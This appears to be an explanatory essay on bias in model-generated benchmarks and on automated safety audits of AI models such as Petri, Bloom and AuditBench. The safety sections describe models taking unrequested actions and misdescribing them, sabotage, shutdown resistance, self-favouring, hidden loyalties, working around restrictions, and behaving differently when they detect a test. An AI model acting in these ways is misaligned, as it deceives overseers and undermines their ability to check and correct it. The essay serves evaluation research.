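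The replay could also create a real own-family advantage. An agent that makes a call the explorer never made gets an error, even if the call would have worked on the live server. This favours agents that approach a task as the explorer did, and models from the explorer's family may be more likely to do so.

Kamiński and colleagues have released every model's result on every task, so anyone could fill in the two-by-two table for GLM and see how much other models' scores also rise on its tasks.

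#### Removing a family's own tasks

To check the ranking, Kamiński and colleagues rescored each model without its own family's tasks. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.997 with the original. GLM-5.1 fell from 50.3% to 46.4% and from second place to third.

The correlation of 0.997 is high mostly because no model family wrote much of the benchmark, which diluted the effect of each family's own tasks, as in Yuan and colleagues' mixed tests. The GLM family wrote about 15% of the tasks, so the 25.5-point gap raised GLM-5.1's overall score by only 3.9 points. GPT-5.4 mini had a larger gap, but its family wrote only 6% of the tasks, so its score rose by 1.7 points. The high correlation is therefore not evidence that a benchmark with a single generator would be safe.

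The check also scores each model on a slightly different set of tasks. If GLM's tasks are easy, removing them only from GLM-5.1's score makes its new result of 46.4% unfairly low compared with the other models' scores. Removing them for every model would be a fairer way to decide whether GLM-5.1 should rank second.

### Policy questions

*PolicyLLM* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces *PolicyBench*, a benchmark of 21,000 items built from Chinese and US policy documents. A pool of models writes the wrong options for its multiple-choice questions. A model is given a question with the correct answer labelled as wrong, and has to propose another plausible answer. This could put the writer at a disadvantage when it takes the test, since it may choose the wrong answer it proposed. An own-family gap on this benchmark could therefore go in either direction.

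The scores also allow a rough check of the grading. Four of the 11 tested models (o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1) also judge open-ended answers. Only the benchmark's top level, which tests whether models can apply policy, has such answers, while the two lower levels use fixed answer keys. If the judges favoured their own answers, their scores should rise more than other models' between the lower levels and the top one.

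| | Average score, lower levels | Score, top level | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 55.3% | 78.2% | 22.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.3% | 72.8% | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.4% | 74.2% | 11.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.7% | 71.1% | 10.4 |
| Average of the seven other models | 55.1% | 70.5% | 15.4 |

The four judges gained 14.6 points on average, slightly less than the others, but their individual gains ranged from 7.5 points above the others' average to 5 points below it. o4-mini's gain might reflect favourable grading or skill at the calculations in the top level. Skill is a plausible explanation because QwQ-32B, which wasn't a judge, gained 20.2 points. The top level also includes questions with fixed answers, which reduce any effect of the judges.

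### Generated and human-written tests

A test that favours no model family can still rank models differently from a human-written one, because the generators may share a bias. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) cites two relevant earlier results. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (*What has been lost with synthetic evaluation?*, 2025) had language models write new versions of two reading-comprehension datasets. The new items were valid under the annotation guidelines but easier for models than the human-written originals. Majurski and Matuszek (*Grounding synthetic data evaluations of language models in unsupervised document corpora*, 2025) found that tests based on real documents can reproduce the rankings from human-curated benchmarks.

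The two findings are compatible, because an easier test can keep the order of the models while shrinking the gaps between them. Suppose two models score 60% and 90% on the human-written items. If the generated items multiply each model's ratio of right to wrong answers by 2.67, the scores become 80% and 96%. The gap falls from 30 points to 16, so a test of the same length will more often fail to distinguish two similar models. Choosing items that models fail can also change the gaps, as it did in M-GATE.

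#### Library documents

Bommarito's own study compares SHELF, a generated test, with two sources of human-written text. SHELF contains 62,899 documents written by 25 language models, each with an assigned subject, genre, audience and other attributes from Library of Congress vocabularies. The study mainly tests embedding models, using a simple classifier on their output to predict each document's subject from 21 classes.

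Bommarito gave 24 embedding models the same task on passages from Project Gutenberg, a collection of mostly old books, and on English catalogue records from LCSHBench, another library benchmark:

| | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SHELF and Gutenberg | 0.87 | 0.61–0.98 |
| SHELF and LCSHBench | 0.77 | 0.43–0.96 |
| Gutenberg and LCSHBench | 0.96 | 0.86–0.99 |

The models rank in much the same order on the generated documents as on the human-written ones, though the rankings from the two human-written sources match each other more closely. The intervals overlap, so this difference may be due to chance.

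On a scale from 0 to 1, 21 models averaged 0.80 on SHELF but only 0.43 on Gutenberg and 0.52 on LCSHBench. One reason is that SHELF's generated documents often name their own subject. In the first 200 words, 19.1% of them do so, compared with 6.1% of Gutenberg passages.

To see how much this mattered, Bommarito deleted words that matched a document's labels. As a control, he deleted the same number of random words from the same document. Deleting the label words lowered the average score by 3.4 points on SHELF and 1.2 on Gutenberg, while deleting random words had almost no effect. The label words therefore explain only a small part of the difference in difficulty. Deleting them also hardly changed the ranking, which had a correlation of 0.987 with the original.

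Bommarito then repeated the comparison with three other subject tasks: finding documents on a subject, grouping documents by subject, and deciding whether two documents share one. Before running them, he defined agreement as a correlation of at least 0.6 with an interval above zero. All three tasks met this standard against both human-written sources, with correlations from 0.81 to 0.95. He points out that the tasks reuse the same documents and labels, so they aren't independent confirmations. They also don't cover genre or audience, because the human-written sources had too few labels for those.

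SHELF also includes a small check for own-family effects, in which four language models classified the documents without any training examples. Their accuracy ranged from 5.3 points lower to 2.7 points higher on documents by their own family than on documents by others. Like Kamiński and colleagues' gaps, these aren't corrected for difficulty, and some writers' documents were generally harder than others' across the four models.

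### The order of the top few

A rank correlation over many models mainly shows that both tests can tell strong models from weak ones. For 24 models without ties, the formula used earlier for eight speech systems becomes

ρ = 1 − Σd² / 2,300

where d is again the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose two tests of 24 models agree perfectly except that the top five come in exactly the opposite order. The squared differences add up to 40, and the correlation is still 0.983. Someone who used the generated test to pick the best model would get the fifth best.

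If the bottom 12 models kept their order exactly and the top 12 came in random order, the expected correlation would be 0.88, about the same as SHELF's correlation with Gutenberg. The top of SHELF's ranking is probably more reliable than that, but we can't tell that from the correlation alone. The formula also gives every place equal weight. With 24 models, a swap between neighbours lowers the correlation by less than 0.001, whether it happens at second place, as with GLM-5.1, or near the bottom.

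Including a few very weak models makes benchmarks appear to agree more, because almost any test will rank those models last. When Bommarito removed the three weakest, the correlation between SHELF and LCSHBench in subject classification fell from 0.77 to 0.66, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.93. The remaining models are still far from equal. The top 12 scores on SHELF's subject task are within 4.6 points of each other, while the full range is 21.7 points.

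Calculating the correlation for the top five models alone would address the right question, but with too little data. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, and a correlation of at least 0.9 in either direction would occur by chance 8% of the time. Comparing the gap between two leading models on both tests, with an error margin for each gap, is more informative.

Even within SHELF, the top model depends on the task. EmbeddingGemma leads Qwen3-Embedding by 0.6 points in classifying documents by subject, but Qwen3-Embedding comes first in finding and grouping them.

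## Safety tests that developers generate with their own models

Developers also use language models to write tests of behaviour, such as whether a new model flatters users, deceives them or favours itself. These tests have no answer key, so a model's score depends on whether a judge finds its behaviour in an invented situation acceptable. The arrangement is most circular when a developer's model invents the situation, plays the user and grades its successor.

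An early example is *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), by Perez, Ringer and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. They used language models to write and filter 154 sets of questions. Many asked whether the tested model agreed with a statement typical of someone with a particular trait, such as a desire for power. Crowdworkers agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels. In these tests, larger models more often repeated a user's opinions back to them. But a model's answers about itself may not match what it does when it has a task and tools, so newer tests simulate whole situations.

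### Petri

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for such tests, in October 2025. A test has five steps:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which describes in ordinary language a situation and what to look for. The tested model never sees it.
2. A language model called the auditor plans the scenario and writes the target's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation.
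3. The auditor plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target uses. It can go back to an earlier point and try something else.
4. A judge scores the transcript for deception, flattery and other traits.
5. Researchers read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

In a first trial with 111 seed instructions and 14 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, slightly ahead of GPT-5. The transcripts also showed some models trying to report a fictional company for harmless acts such as dumping clean water into the ocean, odd behaviour that a score would hide. Anthropic suspects that these models were following a familiar kind of story more than trying to prevent harm.

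For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), the company expanded the set to 181 seed instructions and brought in other companies' models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each audited every target on every seed, and Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 judged each transcript. Each target therefore received

181 × 2 × 3 = 1,086 scores

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, with similar results. But if each judge on the panel were equally lenient towards its own family, the Claude, GPT and Gemini models would each gain a third of that leniency, and xAI's Grok 4 would gain nothing. Grok 4 scored badly for deceiving users, but judge bias can't be the only reason. Anthropic's researchers read its transcripts and found that it repeatedly took actions nobody had requested and then misdescribed them.

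### Bloom

Petri looks for many kinds of bad behaviour at once. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a companion tool from Anthropic that measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. The researcher supplies a description of the behaviour and, optionally, example transcripts. The rest is automatic:

1. Understanding. A model works out what the behaviour is and how it might show itself.
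2. Ideation. It invents scenarios meant to bring the behaviour out, including the user and the target's surroundings.
3. Rollout. It acts out each scenario with the target, playing the user and the tools.
4. Judgment. It scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared, and a final pass summarises the whole set.

Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours: encouraging delusions, carrying out sabotage on instruction, resisting shutdown and favouring themselves. The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios, talked to the models and graded them, including its successor, Claude Opus 4.5.

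#### Agreement with people

Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of several judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. With 40 transcripts, a rough 95% interval around 0.86 runs from 0.75 to 0.92. They note that they had refined the judging prompts by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably raised both models' correlations.

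A high correlation also doesn't rule out favouritism. A judge that scored every Claude transcript one point too low could still put the 40 transcripts in nearly the right order. One could detect this by comparing the judge's error on Claude transcripts with its error on other companies' transcripts.

In a second check, they instructed Claude models to behave in ten odd ways, such as becoming more and more cheerful, and hid these instructions from the judge. Bloom distinguished the altered models from the normal ones in nine cases. The exception was self-promotion, which the normal model did about as often. This is good evidence that Bloom can measure a behaviour a researcher has named. But Bloom received the same description that produced the behaviour, so the check doesn't show that it would detect a behaviour nobody had described.

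#### Other companies' models in the same jobs

The test changed depending on which model wrote the scenarios. When Gupta and colleagues asked for 100 political questions, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than any other model. A model that shows bias only when asked loaded questions would look better when tested with GPT-5's questions.

The results also depend on which model plays the user. In the same scenarios, the increasingly cheerful model and the normal one scored only about one point apart when GPT-5 played the user, compared with about six points when the other models did. An outside auditor that is bad at drawing out a behaviour therefore makes the target look safer. When GPT-5 was the judge, its scores for the same transcript also varied more than those of Claude models, though consistent scores can still be wrong.

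The experiment in which models played the user had only Claude models as targets, so it can't show whether a model playing the user favours its own family.

The test for self-favouring is the most circular of the four. In a closer study of four Claude models, Opus 4.1 ran the test and was also a target, and the identity of each target was visible to it. The results matched the ranking Anthropic had published for Sonnet 4.5's release, with Sonnet 4.5 the least biased. This match is weak confirmation because the examples given to Bloom imitated the earlier test.

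The ranking also depended on how much reasoning Opus 4.1 did. Across four levels of effort, Kendall's W was 0.38, which means an average rank correlation of only 0.17 between levels. Gupta and colleagues write that Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased throughout, but it must have lost that place at least once, because a model ranked least biased at all four levels would by itself raise W to at least 0.6.

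### Missing scenarios and shared standards

In a behavioural test, the generator can leave out whole kinds of situation. If Claude omits a certain way of misleading a user, the test won't cover it, and Claude's successor may have the same gap. Repeating the test with new scenarios from the same model doesn't solve this. Gupta and colleagues found that results usually varied little between sets of scenarios generated from the same description, but one model generated all the sets, so they could share the same omissions.

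*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial check. It contains 56 models built with hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalties, that they don't disclose when asked. Researchers can count how many of these behaviours an automated auditor finds, which measures how well it searches, but only for behaviours that somebody thought to implant.

The judge model may also have learned too lax a standard of acceptable behaviour. If a developer has trained its models to praise users a little too warmly, a judge from the same family may classify that warmth as ordinary politeness and pass the new model. This differs from self-preference because the judge would pass the same reply from any company's model, though models from its own family would write such replies more often.

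Judges differ in their standards. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes regrading a sample of the company's political test with GPT-5. GPT-5 disagreed with Claude that some pairs of answers were uneven, apparently because Claude gave more weight to whether both answers had similar substance and presentation. In these cases, Claude judged its own model family more strictly than GPT-5 did. Neither model's standard is the correct one, so a second judge can reveal such a disagreement but can't resolve it.

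### Scenarios that look like tests

An invented user may be too tidy to be realistic, or an invented company's secrets may be too easy to find. If the model being tested detects that the scenario is invented, it may behave better than it would in real use, or worse because it treats the consequences as unreal.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models recognise tests when asked directly. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models up to five questions about each, such as whether the conversation served a real task or an assessment. Each model's score for a transcript was the share of its answers that pointed to a test. When one random transcript of each kind was compared, the test transcript had the higher score 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, with ties counted as half. Claude Opus 4.6 performed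 best.

They also ran an experiment on real conversations, mostly about coding. Six models had each written the assistant's replies in some of the conversations. Each model then rated about 50 transcripts from each of the six for how test-like they seemed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The replying model's identity explained 11.25% of the variation in ratings, though it should have had no effect because all the conversations were real. Every model rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the least test-like, by 0.155 on average. In further analysis, most of the effect came from the replying model's style, and less from users' tasks.

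Model family mattered much less. Models rated transcripts from their own family 0.498 on average and those from other families 0.521, a difference of 0.023. If the six models were split evenly among three families, this comparison needs no further correction, because overall differences in how high ratings each model gives and receives cancel out.

The experiment varied the assistant's replies, whereas a Petri auditor writes the user's side of the conversation. The results suggest that an auditor's style could make a scenario look artificial to targets from any company, but the experiment didn't measure that effect. If so, using another company's model as the auditor wouldn't necessarily make a test more convincing.

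#### Making the scenarios more realistic

For Petri 2.0, Anthropic added more concrete detail to the seed instructions and had a second model send implausible messages back to the auditor model for rewriting. The detailed instructions alone reduced Claude targets' stated awareness of being tested by a median of 21.7%, the rewriting alone by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. If the two effects were independent, the combined reduction would be about 51%, so they hardly overlap.

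Rates of misbehaviour mostly stayed the same. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but Anthropic's reading of the transcripts suggests this was because the temptations had become so subtle that some models missed them.

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool descriptions and code. The rate at which a model mistook the audit for the real conversation rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. The rate at which targets cheated on their tasks didn't change significantly. Both results suggest that recognising a test has had a limited effect on many of these behaviours so far. But most of the audits were still recognisable, so neither study shows what the targets would do if they were fully convinced that the conversations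 were real.

### The tests in 2026 system cards

Anthropic says it has used Petri in the safety assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The results appear in system cards, the reports on testing and risks that developers publish with new models. Anthropic also runs a larger internal audit. The audit of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 consisted of 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenario descriptions, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the system card. Anthropic had previously used an older model as the auditor so that a model would not grade itself. This time Mythos Preview also audited itself, and Anthropic found no sign that it favoured itself.

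The summary's *Section 4b* page describes a separate test of whether Claude models rate transcripts more highly when told that Claude wrote them. For Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, the difference was below 0.2 points out of 10. This suggests that the label has little effect on these models' ratings, but it doesn't rule out preference leakage, which doesn't depend on the judge being told or recognizing who wrote the text.

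The audits don't always favour the newest model. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on overall misaligned behaviour than the earlier Opus 5. This counts against the simplest worry, that each new model automatically gets a better grade. It is little evidence about leniency towards Claude models in general, which would improve both models' results.

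Test awareness makes such comparisons harder to interpret. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (November 2026), the forum writer cheema highlighted figures from the system card for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had examined the model's internal activity during the audit and judged that test awareness shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. In cheema's view, Anthropic barely estimates how this changed the model's behaviour.

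To see why it matters, suppose both models misbehave in 10% of situations they take for real and in 2% of those where they act on a suspicion of being tested. The audit would then show

Opus 5: 0.68 × 10% + 0.32 × 2% = 7.4%

Mythos 5.2: 0.57 × 10% + 0.43 × 2% = 6.6%

The newer model would look a little safer even though its behaviour in real use had not changed. If models behave worse when they suspect a test, the newer model would look a little less safe instead.

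### Outside models, real conversations and human authors

Developers say they use models mainly for speed. Anthropic argues that hand-built tests take a long time to make and soon become obsolete, because they leak into training data or become too easy for newer models. Gupta and colleagues produced their four benchmarks in only a few days. They also have a reason to prefer a Claude model, since Opus 4.1 agreed best with their labels and was best at eliciting the odd behaviours.

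That is a good argument for including Opus 4.1, but not for using it alone. Each outside generator may find situations that Claude misses, even if it is a weaker auditor overall, and averaging the results could hide them. For a safety test, it makes more sense to look at the worst result that any competent auditor obtains and have people read the transcripts behind it.

Tests built from real conversations don't need an invented user. In an OpenAI method that Li and colleagues tested, researchers remove the last reply from a real conversation and have the new model write another. The older model's earlier replies remain, however. Even when Li and colleagues regenerated up to nine messages, the identity of the original model still explained 8% to 11% of the variation in how much the transcripts looked like tests.

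Rare behaviour is harder to find with this approach. Anthropic monitored internal use and found that Mythos 5.1 worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A random sample of 300 conversations would almost certainly contain no such case, while a scenario designed to elicit the behaviour might produce one quickly. Real data also can't cover situations that no user has yet created.

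People write the seed instructions for Petri, which makes it less circular than Bloom at the first step, but their choices can introduce selection bias. Anthropic advises them to test drafts on several models, sometimes including Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it misbehaves more readily. Keeping the drafts that make an older model misbehave could exaggerate how much newer models have improved.

Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, so that others will see its results as neutral. The current version of Petri can also run Bloom's tests and place a target model inside the real software that coding agents use. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists a team at the UK's AI Security Institute as a partner, and the institute has used Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI safety research. When a developer uses Petri to test its own models, the tests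 are still not independent, because the developer chooses the auditor, the judge and the scenarios. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself.
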